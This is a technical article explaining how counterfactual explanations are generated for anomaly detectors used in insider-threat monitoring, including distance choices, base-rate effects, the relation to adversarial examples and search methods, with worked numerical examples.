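# Counterfactual explanations for high-stakes anomaly classifiers: how they are generated and where they can mislead

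## Anomaly detectors, alerts and the people they flag

An anomaly detector is a model that scores how unusual a record is, compared with data it treats as normal, and flags the record if the score passes a threshold. Banks use detectors on payments, online services on logins, and employers on staff activity on company computers. In these cases the flagged record describes something a person did, and someone has to decide whether to investigate that person. A counterfactual explanation can help with that decision. It explains the flag by giving a similar record that the detector would not have flagged.

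In the workplace, the problem is called insider-threat detection, which means finding employees who misuse the access their job gives them, for instance by copying confidential files before they leave the company. Few companies will publish their employees' logs, so researchers mostly use simulated ones, above all the CERT (Computer Emergency Response Team) insider-threat data from Carnegie Mellon University.

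### From log to record

A log is a list of time-stamped events. The *Release 4, Dataset 2 Notes*, which accompany CERT release r4.2, describe separate files for logons and logoffs, connections of removable drives, web visits, emails, and copies of files to removable media. Every line gives a date, a user and a computer, plus details such as the web address or file name. Before a detector can score anything, its builder has to decide what counts as one record.

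Each record usually covers one day of a user's activity. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies that used the CERT data and found that daily summaries were the standard. These summaries contain counts, such as how many emails a user sent or how many files they copied, along with averages and variances. The record is then a row of numbers that doesn't preserve the order of events within the day.

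Other researchers keep the order of events. In *LAN*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a detector that scores single activities. They merged the log files, sorted each user's events by time and cut them into sessions that run from logon to logoff. They then gave each event a number equal to its activity code times 24, plus the hour of the day. If file copying has code 3, a copy made between ten and eleven at night becomes 3 × 24 + 22 = 94, and a session becomes a sequence of such numbers. They also dropped repeated web requests within the same hour, which cut r4.2 from 32.8 million events to about 7.7 million.

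The way activity is encoded in columns limits what any later explanation can mention. An explanation of a detector that uses daily counts cannot refer to the order of events. Hour codes do not distinguish 22:01 from 22:59. If the worker copied the files because an auditor had asked for them, the explanation cannot mention the request unless a column records it.

### Three kinds of detector

Some detectors measure distance from normal data. *Achieving Counterfactual Explanation for Sequence Anomaly Detection* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses one called Deep SVDD, in which a neural network turns each sequence into a point *r* in a space of many dimensions. Training pulls the points of normal sequences towards a common centre *c*, and the anomaly score of a new sequence is its squared distance from that centre, ‖*r* − *c*‖². Local outlier factor, an older method, compares the density of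 records around a given record with the density around its neighbours. It doesn't rely on a single centre, and it can detect a point just outside a tight cluster.

A second family of detectors learns to predict or reproduce normal activity and scores a record by the size of the error. DeepLog, a widely used example, predicts each log entry from the entries before it. An autoencoder compresses a record, rebuilds it, and uses the mismatch as the score. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) audits language-model detectors that treat each day of activity as a text. The score is the average of −log *p* over the pieces of that text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A piece with probability one in a thousand adds 6.9 to the sum, compared with about 0.7 for a piece with probability one half.

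Supervised classifiers learn from cases labelled as misuse or as normal. Random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, are the common choices for daily counts. Their scores measure how closely a record resembles past misuse, not how unusual it is, though organisations can threshold and review them in the same way as anomaly scores. But real organisations have few confirmed insiders to learn from. Jurišić and Tomičić report that isolation forest often beats complex supervised models when the training data are scarce or unrepresentative. Isolation forest is an unsupervised method that scores a record by how few random cuts separate it from the rest.

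Whatever the method, someone has to set the threshold above which a score becomes an alert. Cai and colleagues first chose the threshold that maximised the share of malicious activities caught minus the share of normal activities wrongly flagged. At that setting, their detector caught 89% of the malicious activities in r4.2 and flagged 14% of the normal ones. They also set the threshold according to how many activities reviewers can inspect. If reviewers can inspect the most suspicious 5%, the detector catches 68% of the malicious activities. That is still a heavy load, because the half-year of test data probably holds about a third of the 7.7 million events, which would leave reviewers with well over 100,000 activities to read. With this kind of threshold, a record can also be below the threshold one month and above it the next because reviewers have time to inspect more, even though the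 person's behaviour hasn't changed.

### An alert and a finding

An alert is a record that the system flags for a person to review. It is not evidence of misconduct. Angdembay gives three reasons why a day can score high: it is unusual for that worker, the worker differs from the people the detector learned from, or the record contains fields that are hard to predict. The score does not indicate which reason applies. If the reference population (the people or records that define "normal") is mostly sales staff, a systems administrator may score high every day just by doing the job. Even a day that is unusual for the worker may have an innocent explanation, such as a deadline the next day.

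To move from an alert to a finding of misconduct, someone has to establish that the flagged person, rather than another user of the same account, took the action; that the rules forbade it; and, for most serious charges, that the person meant to do it. Guidance from the CERT Insider Threat Center therefore separates detecting an anomaly from the inquiry that confirms or refutes it, and Angdembay builds the audit on this distinction.

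Setting off an alert can be ordinary, as one of the few descriptions of real data shows. *Developing Visualisations to Enhance an Insider Threat Product* (Graham, Kukla and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly 900,000 alerts that a company with over 15,000 users had collected in 27 months. These alerts came from rules that analysts had written, not from an anomaly detector. After the researchers removed faulty data, more than 13,500 users still had at least one alert. The faulty data included over 100,000 alerts from a single pseudo-account that kept setting off the same alert on the same application. Graham and colleagues note that the vast majority of what anomaly detectors find is also benign.

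### Precision, recall and the base rate

Three numbers describe how often a detector errs. Recall is the share of real insiders it flags, the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent people it flags, and precision is the share of alerts that are correct. Precision matters most to someone who has just received an alert.

Suppose a company has 4,000 workers, 5 of them insiders, and a detector that catches 4 of the 5 and flags 1% of everyone else. Recall is 80%, which sounds good, and a 1% false-alarm rate sounds better. But 1% of 3,995 innocent workers is about 40 people. The reviewer receives 44 alerts, of which 4 are right:

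precision = 4 / (4 + 40) ≈ 9%

The detector is useful, since a flagged worker is about 70 times as likely to be an insider as a worker picked at random. Still, ten out of eleven flagged people did nothing wrong. This is because the base rate, the share of insiders among all workers, is so low that the small fraction of innocent workers who are flagged outnumbers the flagged insiders, even though the detector catches nearly all insiders.

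Catching the fifth insider would raise precision only to 11%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 50%, with 4 innocent people among 8 alerts. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is also what limits the performance of detectors of computer break-ins. The journal version (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, which Axelsson admits was surprising.

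The calculation above also favors the detector, because it judges each worker only once. Many detectors score each day separately. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per day, an innocent employee who works 250 days a year can expect two or three alerts annually. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

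### The CERT data

The company ExactData and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute generated the CERT data for a research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes the method, which uses a program to simulate the computer activity of a large organisation over 500 days. The simulated employees have friends, interests, a personality profile and a level of job satisfaction, all of which influence the logged activity. For example, an employee whose satisfaction drops starts arriving late. The makers then added incidents scripted with the help of counter-intelligence experts. In one script, after heavy layoffs in a department, an angry employee who kept their job uploads company documents to Dropbox for personal gain.

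Two releases matter most. Release r4.2 has 1,000 users and 70 insiders, who follow three scripts. Release r6.2 has 4,000 users and 5 insiders, each with a different script. Besides the Dropbox case, one insider uploads data to WikiLeaks after hours, one steals data on a thumb drive while job-hunting, one is a systems administrator who captures a supervisor's password with a keylogger, and one searches a colleague's machine and emails files home over three months.

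Published descriptions of r4.2 do not always agree. Cheng and colleagues state that they used version 4.2 but give it 3,995 benign employees and 5 insiders, which are the numbers for r6.2. Cai and colleagues count 70 insiders among the 1,000 employees of r4.2, and Angdembay reports the same total from the official answers, split 30, 30 and 10 over the three scripts. The release notes do not settle the matter. They describe an unrealistically high amount of malicious activity, which fits 70 insiders, but one line still mentions "two instances of insider threats", perhaps left over from an earlier release. The best source for the right figure is the answer key that comes with the data, which lists each incident with its user and its start and end times, although Angdembay had to correct the incident dates before using them.

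The mix-up matters because precision depends on the base rate. If the detector from the worked example, with its 80% recall and 1% false-alarm rate, is run on the population of r4.2, it catches 56 insiders and flags about 9 innocent workers. Its precision is then 86% instead of 9%, though the detector is no better. Jurišić and Tomičić found that nearly half of the studies they reviewed relied on r4.2 and less than a quarter on r6.2, and they speak of a "performance bubble". They add that researchers rarely report how many alerts an analyst must review to find one insider. Results on ChimeraLog, a newer simulated dataset, are another hint that CERT is easy. According to ChimeraLog's project page, *Dataset and Source Code*, existing detectors average an F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) of 0.83 on ChimeraLog and 0.99 on CERT.

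In the CERT data, unusual behaviour is a sign of misconduct partly because the makers arranged it so, and a larger or harder simulation would not by itself remove this limit. The release notes say that after-hours logins and after-hours use of thumb drives "are intended to be significant". Glasser and Lindauer acknowledge that researchers can use the data to confirm that a detector finds the 0.1% of users who plug in USB drives most often, but not that such users are more likely to be malicious. Similarly, an experiment on CERT can test whether an explanation picks out the scripted entries, but not whether entries of that kind point to wrongdoing in a real office.

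### What reviewers ask for

There is little evidence on what reviewers want. Graham and colleagues asked analysts at a large customer of the monitoring product to rate possible tasks from 1 to 5, and got eight replies. Seeing the details of a specific user, event or alert tied for first with finding users whose activity is anomalous, at 4.63. Extracting a specific user's typical activity scored 4.57 and understanding anomalous events 4.50. Comparison tasks scored lowest. The leader of the group also valued alerts from the analysts' own rules above those from the AI component. The analysts had helped to write the rules and knew what triggered them, but found it hard to understand why the AI flagged some events and not others.

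The most familiar remedy is feature attribution, which assigns each feature of the record (a column such as the number of emails, or a single log entry) a share of the responsibility for the score. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average how much each feature adds to the score over every order in which the features could be added. Some researchers instead use attention weights, the numbers by which certain neural networks weight the entries of a sequence. Cheng and colleagues object that in one such detector these weights reflect how much an entry helps predict the next event, which is not strictly a measure of what made the sequence anomalous.

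Attribution divides a record's anomaly score among its features, while a counterfactual changes the record until the alert disappears. If a worker is flagged for copying 40 files late one evening, an attribution might assign most of the score to the number of copies without showing how many would have been unremarkable. A counterfactual might show that copying 12 files that evening would not have triggered an alert.

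## What a counterfactual explanation is and how nearness is measured

Suppose a detector uses only two columns: the number of files a worker copied in a month and the number of nights they logged in. The anomaly score is files/50 + nights/2, and the detector flags any record that scores above 4. A worker with 150 files and 4 nights scores 3 + 2 = 5, so a reviewer gets an alert. If the worker had copied 50 fewer files, the score would have been 4, with no alert. Two fewer nights would have had the same effect. Both explanations are true, and someone has to decide which one the reviewer sees.

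### The definition

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, wanted to explain automated decisions to the people affected without describing how the model works internally. In their best-known example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it if the income had been £45,000. The explanation has the general form "the model returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned *p′* if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same". They cite one close forerunner, a method by Martens and Provost that removed words from web pages until a classifier no longer labelled them "adult".

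Many changed records fit this form. For example, an empty month would also clear the alert. Wachter and colleagues therefore add that an ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) makes this a strict condition. A record *c* is a counterfactual to *x* only if the model classifies the two differently and no other record classified differently from *x* is nearer to it. Several records can be equally near, so *x* can have more than one counterfactual.

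The change should be no larger than necessary, because a larger one can include parts that have no effect. Suppose an explanation lists two fewer nights and 30 fewer emails. Together these changes clear the alert, but this detector ignores emails, so a reader would wrongly take the emails for part of the reason.

### The closest possible world

The phrase "as little as possible" comes from philosophy. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, holds that "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when some possible world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A but without C. Whether a counterfactual is true therefore depends on what counts as similar. Lewis thinks we can say that if Caesar had been in command in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, but not both together, because different contexts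 call for different standards of similarity.

Lewis measures how near a possible world is to ours by ranking kinds of similarity. Avoiding large violations of the laws of nature matters most, then keeping as much of history as possible exactly the same, then avoiding small violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. Everyday resemblance would give the wrong answer about what would have happened if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button. We think there would have been a war, but a world in which the signal fails in the wire looks far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis found this ranking by starting from conditionals that people already accept and choosing the standard of similarity that makes them true.

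Explanations of a detector differ from this in two ways. First, Lewis starts with a supposition and asks what would follow, whereas Wachter and colleagues start with the outcome they want and search for a supposition that produces it. Second, Lewis had accepted answers against which to calibrate the distance, and the designer of an explanation does not. Anyone with access to the detector can check whether a conditional is true by running the changed record through it, but nobody can look up which of the many true conditionals is the right one to give.

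### The objective, term by term

Wachter and colleagues search for the changed record *x′* that minimises

λ · (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *f*(*x′*) is the model's output for the changed record and *y′* is the desired output, so the squared term penalizes missing the target. For the two-column detector, *y′* would be 4. The second term, *d*, is the distance between the original record and the changed one. The weight λ sets how much a miss counts relative to that distance. The method solves for *x′*, then increases λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target.

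The weight matters because, with a penalty of this kind, the score never quite reaches its target. If each night adds 1 unit of distance, the best record in the example scores 4 + 1/λ for any λ above 1. With λ = 10 it scores 4.1, with λ = 100 it scores 4.01, and the detector still flags both. In practice, one has to aim slightly below the threshold and test the result. The paper's diabetes example may show the same shortfall. The target was a patient risk score of 0.5, and the published counterfactuals give 0.51.

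For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD is the median of the gaps between each person's value for a feature and the median value across a set of people. If five workers log in on 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9 nights, the median is 2, the gaps are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 7, and the MAD is 1. Changing the 9 to 30 leaves the MAD at 1, while the standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 11, so one extreme worker can't distort a scale based on the MAD. Dividing by the MAD also means that a change of a given size adds less to the distance when the feature varies a lot between people. Adding up absolute changes (the L1 or Manhattan distance) tends to leave most features untouched, which keeps the explanation short.

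### An example from law school

Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades, with 0 as the average. Its inputs are the students' earlier grade-point average (GPA), entrance-exam score and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They chose data known to produce biased models. For one black student with a GPA of 3.3 and an exam score of 28.0, the network predicted −0.77, and they asked what would have made the prediction 0.

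| Distance | Race free to take any value | Race restricted to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean, unscaled | GPA 3.5, exam 28.1, race −0.3 | GPA 5.3, exam 28.9, race 0 |
| Squared Euclidean, scaled by standard deviation | GPA 3.5, exam 39.8, race 0.4 | GPA 3.4, exam 33.4, race 0 |
| L1, scaled by MAD | GPA 3.3, exam 34.4, race 0.1 | GPA 3.3, exam 33.5, race 0 |

Race is coded as 0 or 1, so a value of −0.3 is meaningless. Running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then keeping the nearer result, avoids such values. With the unscaled distance, the counterfactual for one student then has a GPA of 5.3, on a scale that normally ends at 4, and for another it has a GPA of 8.4. This happens because GPA covers a much smaller range than exam scores, so a jump of two points adds little to the distance. Scaling removes these absurd grades, and the MAD version leaves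 GPA unchanged. The resulting explanation for one student is that the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 on the exam and been white.

### The distance decides the reason

The student's three explanations at least agree about race. With the two-column detector, a change of distance can replace one reason with another.

| Distance | Nearest record that clears the alert |
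|---|---|
| L1, MADs of 20 files and 1 night | 2 fewer nights (cost 2, against 2.5 for 50 fewer files) |
| L1, MADs of 20 files and 0.5 nights | 50 fewer files (cost 2.5, against 4 for 2 fewer nights) |
| Euclidean, unscaled | about 0.08 fewer files and 2 fewer nights |
| Euclidean, unscaled, files counted in hundreds | about 47 fewer files and 0.12 fewer nights |
| Euclidean, scaled by 20 files and 1 night | about 19.5 fewer files and 1.2 fewer nights |

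The worker, the detector and the score are the same in every row, so the choice of distance determines which reason the reviewer reads. With the L1 distance, the nearest counterfactual always makes the whole change in one column, and the MADs determine which. Euclidean distance squares each change, so one large change adds more distance than two moderate ones, and the nearest counterfactual spreads the change over both columns. Without scaling, the explanation depends on the units. Counting files in hundreds gives an explanation about files, while counting them individually gives one about nights.

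The MAD depends on the reference population. Among support staff, whose night work varies, the MAD for nights might be 1, while in a payroll team it might be 0.5. The same record then yields "too many nights" when the software compares the worker with support staff and "too many files" when it compares them with payroll. If more than half of the group never log in at night, the median and the MAD are both 0, and the formula divides by zero. This is common in activity logs, where most people never do the things that detectors are built to flag. The programmer has to substitute a small number for the MAD, and the choice determines how much each night adds to the distance.

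An outsider, such as a company that buys a detector, may never see the training data and so may be unable to compute the MAD. *CERTIFAI* (2019), an early tool for generating counterfactuals, scales by MAD only when it has access to that data.

Researchers have tried many other distances. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how to evaluate explanations, lists several, including the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlations between features, and the Gower distance, which divides each numerical difference by the feature's range and counts any difference between categories as 1. The review notes that the choice of distance significantly affects the results. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a generic distance may not match the model's own measure of similarity. This can happen with Deep SVDD, because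 two records with nearly equal column values can be far apart in the space where the detector measures distance.

*P²CE* (2026) avoids choosing a single distance measure by using several at once, including the average change, the largest change and the number of features changed. It keeps every record unless another is at least as good on all measures and better on at least one. This helps with the choice between one large change and several small ones, but not with the choice of scale. With MADs of 20 and 1, "50 fewer files" has a larger average and maximum change than "2 fewer nights" and alters the same number of features, so the method would drop it.

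Philosophers face a similar problem when they rank possible worlds by overall similarity. Kroedel and Huber, in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, argue that Arrow's theorem, which limits how a fair voting rule can combine voters' rankings, also limits how different respects of similarity can be combined into one ranking. A scaled distance avoids this problem by setting an exchange rate between features, such as 20 files to one night. The rate is an assumption, so readers can judge an explanation more easily if it includes the rate.

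### Adversarial examples

Security researchers solve the same minimisation problem to find adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. For instance, adding faint noise to a photograph can make an image classifier label it as a different object. Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but they say that adversarial examples usually involve tiny changes to many variables, whereas an explanation should change only a few. They add that the altered images seem to lie just outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a possible world.

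Browne and Swift reject both points in *Semantics and explanation* (2020). An attack that changes one pixel is as sparse as possible, and it fools many networks without explaining anything. Adversarial images also still work after someone prints them and photographs the print, so they are physically possible. Browne and Swift argue that the difference is in what the features mean. An applicant understands "income", but nobody learns anything from being told that a picture was classified as a building because of how red one pixel is.

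Freiesleben replies that attackers also work with meaningful columns. An applicant might get a loan by claiming two more pets than they own, if the model uses that field and the bank doesn't check it. Freiesleben instead distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by requiring only the former to be misclassified. A classifier of handwritten digits that never made a mistake would still have counterfactuals, because one could alter a 3 until it became a 9 and was correctly classified as a 9, but it would have no adversarial examples. A lesser difference is that an attack can work without being the nearest one possible.

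Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples overlap heavily in practice, even though Freiesleben's argument seems to settle the definition. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent, and derives upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

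For alerts about people, the correctness test can depend on a fact that isn't in the record. The detector doesn't flag the changed record with 150 files and 2 nights. If the worker was stealing those files, the detector has missed a theft and the record is an adversarial example. But the detector would be right not to flag the same numbers if they came from a routine backup.

### Feature attributions

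A feature attribution for the same alert can point to a different column from the counterfactual. Measured from a record of zeros, files contribute 3 points of the score and nights 2, so the attribution ranks files first. With MADs of 20 and 1, the counterfactual changes nights instead. The two results do not conflict. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe the two kinds of explanation as answers to different questions, "why" and "why not".

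Attributions also depend on a hidden choice, the starting point. If the starting point is a typical worker with 100 files and 1 night, files contribute 1 point and nights contribute 1.5, which reverses their order.

Wachter and colleagues also object to a common family of attribution methods that fit a simple model around a single decision and use it to estimate each feature's importance. Such a model can be arbitrarily bad for other inputs, and they show that its importance estimates can vary widely even with only one variable. A counterfactual makes a smaller claim, which one run of the detector can confirm or refute.

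### Counterfactuals about the world

"Two fewer nights and there would have been no alert" describes how the detector responds to a row of numbers in which one number is different, though it sounds like a statement about the worker's life. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their definition can be applied without knowing what causes what, and that it treats the variables as if they were independent.

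A causal counterfactual, by contrast, accounts for how changing one variable affects others. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) calls interventionist, one sets a variable to its new value, cuts its links to whatever normally determines it, and then updates everything that depends on it. Suppose the worker copied all 150 files at night, the same number each night. One night fewer would also have meant about 37 fewer files, and the score would have been 2.25 + 1.5 = 3.75. One night fewer would therefore actually have been enough, although the explanation specifies two.

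Wachter and colleagues defend leaving causes out on the grounds that people can use an explanation to check their data for mistakes, and a mistake in one field does not spread to the others. If two daytime sessions were logged as night sessions because the clock was set wrong, the correct record has 2 nights and still 150 files, which is the record the explanation describes. Wachter and colleagues add that accurate causal models are hard to build and hard to explain to lay people.

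Some methods fall in between. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) adds the distance between the observed features to the distance between the hidden causes that a causal model assigns to them. It therefore needs the causal model that Wachter and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Validity, proximity and actionability

Researchers judge counterfactuals by several properties. Sparsity (changing few features) and plausibility (resembling real records) conflict with each other and need their own discussion. The usual definition of each of the three properties below fails in some cases, though these properties seem simpler.

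A counterfactual is valid if the changed record gets a different output from the detector. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses the term for single records and also for methods, where it means the proportion of people for whom the method finds a valid record. Rounding can make a valid record invalid. The last distance in the table above gave a change of 19.5 fewer files and 1.2 fewer nights, which a programmer might round to 20 files and 1 night because half a file can't be copied. The rounded record has 130 files and 3 nights and scores 2.6 + 1.5 = 4.1, which the detector flags. A valid record can also become invalid later, for example if it scores exactly 4 and the company lowers the threshold to 3.9.

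A valid explanation is also easy to mistake for a rule. Amgoud and Cooper call a counterfactual weakly valid if the new values change the outcome when the rest of the record stays the same, and strongly valid if every record with those values gets a different outcome. "Two nights" is only weakly valid, since a colleague with 2 nights and 200 files scores 5, so the explanation does not support treating two nights a month as a safe limit. Amgoud and Cooper also prove that no method can guarantee strong validity while always returning an answer and using only values that differ from the original.

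Proximity is the size of the total change under the chosen distance. *CEL* (2026), a recent benchmark, uses Euclidean distance for numbers, and for mixed data combines it with a count of the categories that differ. With such a count, moving a worker to the neighbouring team is as large a change as moving them to another profession. Turning categories into numbers can be worse. In Cai and colleagues' coding (activity code times 24, plus the hour), copying a file at 23:00 becomes 95. Copying a file an hour later, at midnight, becomes 72, while a completely different activity at midnight becomes 96 and so is numerically closer to the original.

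A change that is small by a distance metric may also not seem small to people. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which the usual metrics differed notably from users' preferences, and proposes weighting each feature by how hard the individual finds it to change. In a follow-up, the researchers interviewed 43 people to test this and related hypotheses. The proposal suits a loan applicant better than a reviewer, who isn't going to change anything and wants to know what triggered the alert.

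An explanation is actionable if it changes only things the person can change. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou, 2025) gives the example of a birth date, which could in principle be any date but which nobody can change. One remedy, which *Fair Recourse for All* adopts, is to let users name the features they are willing to change. Alerts add another difficulty, because last month's activity is already over. "Two fewer nights" is therefore actionable only as advice for the future, and only if the worker, not a manager, sets the rota.

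Restricting explanations to changeable features has a serious drawback when the aim is to examine the detector. Suppose the detector adds 1 point for contractors and flags a contractor with 100 files and 4 nights at 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. A permanent colleague with the same activity scores 4 and is not flagged. If the software may not alter employment status, it will propose fewer files or fewer nights, and the reviewer will not learn that status made the difference. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues therefore require actionability only for explanations that guide a person's own decisions. They drop it for explanations that investigate a model, because bias often involves features that people cannot change.

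Lifting the restriction may not reveal a bias. In the law-school example, the explanations for black students changed their race but those for white students did not, even though both came from the same network. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes a protected attribute is evidence that the decision depended on it, but that one that leaves the attribute unchanged is not evidence that it was irrelevant.

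## Finding a counterfactual for an anomaly detector

A lender's model sorts applicants into two labelled groups, so the counterfactual for a refused applicant lies among applicants whom the model would approve. Most anomaly detectors have no second labelled group, so the search is for the nearest record whose score is at or below the threshold:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *s*(*x′*) ≤ *t*

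Here *s* is the anomaly score and *t* is the threshold. The threshold is a strict condition, so a solution can't stop just short of it, as some did with the penalty Wachter and colleagues used.

It is difficult to search for a counterfactual starting from a flagged record. Amico, Matthews and colleagues (2025) point out in *DCFO* that outliers are few, often far from normal records and often far from each other. One worker's record may stand out for night logins and another's for huge emails, so finding a change that clears the first alert doesn't help to find one that clears the second.

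### When one change is not enough

Suppose a detector uses two columns, files copied and night logins, each measured as a deviation from the typical worker. Normal records lie within distance 2 of the origin, and the detector flags everything outside that circle. A worker's record is at (3, 4), which is √(9 + 16) = 5 from the centre. The shortest way into the circle is straight towards the centre, and it reaches the edge at two-fifths of the original distance:

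(3, 4) × 2/5 = (1.2, 1.6)

No change to one column alone can clear this alert. Setting files to its typical value gives (0, 4), which is still 4 from the centre, and setting nights to its typical value gives (3, 0), which is still 3 from it. The L1 distance produced one-column explanations for the detector in the previous section, but here it gives about (1.41, 1.41), which also changes both columns.

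In this example, either column alone would have triggered the alert. A reviewer who learns that fewer files would not have cleared it might wrongly conclude that the files didn't matter.

The same problem can arise when no column is very unusual. A record with 100 columns, each 0.5 from its typical value, is again at a distance of 5 from the centre. An explanation would have to reset 84 of the columns to exactly their typical values to bring the distance down to 2, so any explanation that lists only three or four columns is invalid.

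For DBSCAN, a common clustering algorithm, the counterfactual follows directly from the geometry of the circle. DBSCAN looks for "core" records, which have at least a minimum number of records within a radius ε, and labels a record as noise if no core record lies within ε of it. *ExDBSCAN* (Matthews, Zimek and colleagues, 2026) draws a line from the noise record to the nearest core record and stops at distance ε from the core record. With a core record at the origin and ε = 2, this gives (1.2, 1.6) again. The paper proves that the new record always belongs to the cluster, and validity was 100% in tests on 30 datasets. Few detectors have such a simple rule, so most need a search.

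### Following the slope

If the score changes smoothly, the search can step against its gradient, which points in the direction where the score rises fastest. If the score in the circle example is the squared distance from the centre, the record at (3, 4) scores 25 and the threshold is 4. The gradient there is (6, 8), and subtracting 0.1 times the gradient moves the record to (2.4, 3.2), which scores 16. After four such steps, the score is 4.19 and the detector still flags the record. The fifth step lowers the score to 2.68, moving the record further inside the circle than necessary. Practical methods add a distance term that pulls the modified record back towards the original.

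Gradient-based search suits Deep SVDD and autoencoders because they are neural networks, whose gradients software can compute. *CANDICE* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain alerts about network traffic. It minimizes the sum of a penalty for failing to change the prediction, a Mahalanobis distance and an L1 distance. The search doesn't change fixed properties such as the network protocol, and it keeps every other feature within an allowed range, so it can't propose a packet of negative size. It runs for up to 500 steps and stops at the first valid record, which saves time but may not give the nearest one.

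Even when a gradient exists, it can be of little use. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2025) compared several methods on neural networks that separate attacks from harmless traffic. The method of Wachter and colleagues took at most 0.04 seconds per record, but almost none of its counterfactuals were valid on any of the three datasets. A plausible cause is that a very confident classifier gives nearly the same output for all nearby records, so there is hardly any slope to follow. The problem is worse with isolation forest, because its score depends on a count of cuts. The score therefore changes in steps, and its slope is zero almost everywhere.

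### A score that jumps

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around a record with the density around its neighbours. The score mostly changes smoothly as the record's values change, but it can jump. The calculation starts from each record's *k* nearest neighbours and has three steps.

1. The reachability distance from a record *p* to a neighbour *o* is the ordinary distance between them, or the distance from *o* to its own *k*-th neighbour if that is larger. This keeps very close pairs from distorting the result.
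2. The local density of *p* is *k* divided by the sum of its reachability distances to its *k* neighbours.
3. The LOF score is the average local density of the neighbours divided by the local density of *p*.

A score near 1 means the record is about as crowded as its neighbours. A common threshold is 1.5, which flags a record if its neighbours are on average more than 1.5 times as crowded as it is.

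To see the jump, let *k* be 1 and suppose four colleagues copied 0, 1, 11 and 15 gigabytes of data in a month. The flagged worker copied 5.

| Gigabytes copied | Nearest colleague | LOF score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 5.9 | 1 | 4.9 |
| 6.1 | 11 | 1.2 |

Up to 6 gigabytes, the detector compares the worker with the colleague at 1 gigabyte, whose own nearest neighbour is only 1 gigabyte away, so a gap of 4 or 5 gigabytes is large. Just above 6 gigabytes, the nearest colleague is the one at 11, whose nearest neighbour is 4 gigabytes away, so a gap of 4.9 gigabytes is unremarkable.

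A search that follows the gradient from 5 gigabytes moves down and stops at 2.5, a change of 2.5 gigabytes. The nearest counterfactual is just above 6, a change of little more than 1. It is also an odd explanation, because it implies the worker would have avoided the alert by copying more. The detector does behave this way, but only because it switches to another comparison group, and a reader can't tell that from the numbers alone.

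### Trial and error

A search can work without gradients by trying many candidate records and checking the detector's output for each. EACE (Explain Anomaly via Counterfactual Explanations), which Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, favours the best ones, and combines and randomly alters them to produce the next generation. According to Amico and colleagues, EACE evaluates candidates by whether they change the detector's decision, how dense their surroundings are and how close they lie to the boundary between flagged and unflagged records. They add that its search does poorly when the outliers are not extremely far from other records.

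*BayCon* (2022) uses Bayesian optimisation to choose its trials more carefully. It starts with random variations on the flagged record and gives higher scores to those that produce the desired output, stay close to the original and change few features. It then fits a random forest to predict the scores of untried records. Next, it tries records whose predicted scores are high or uncertain, and refits the forest with the results.

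The three parts of the mark are multiplied together, so if the detector reports only "flagged" or "not flagged", every flagged candidate gets zero, however close it came to the threshold. The random forest has nothing to learn from until a candidate happens to go unflagged. This may partly explain why BayCon struggled with DBSCAN, which gives no score. In most of the DBSCAN tests by Matthews and colleagues, BayCon succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts.

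### Dividing the space into smooth regions

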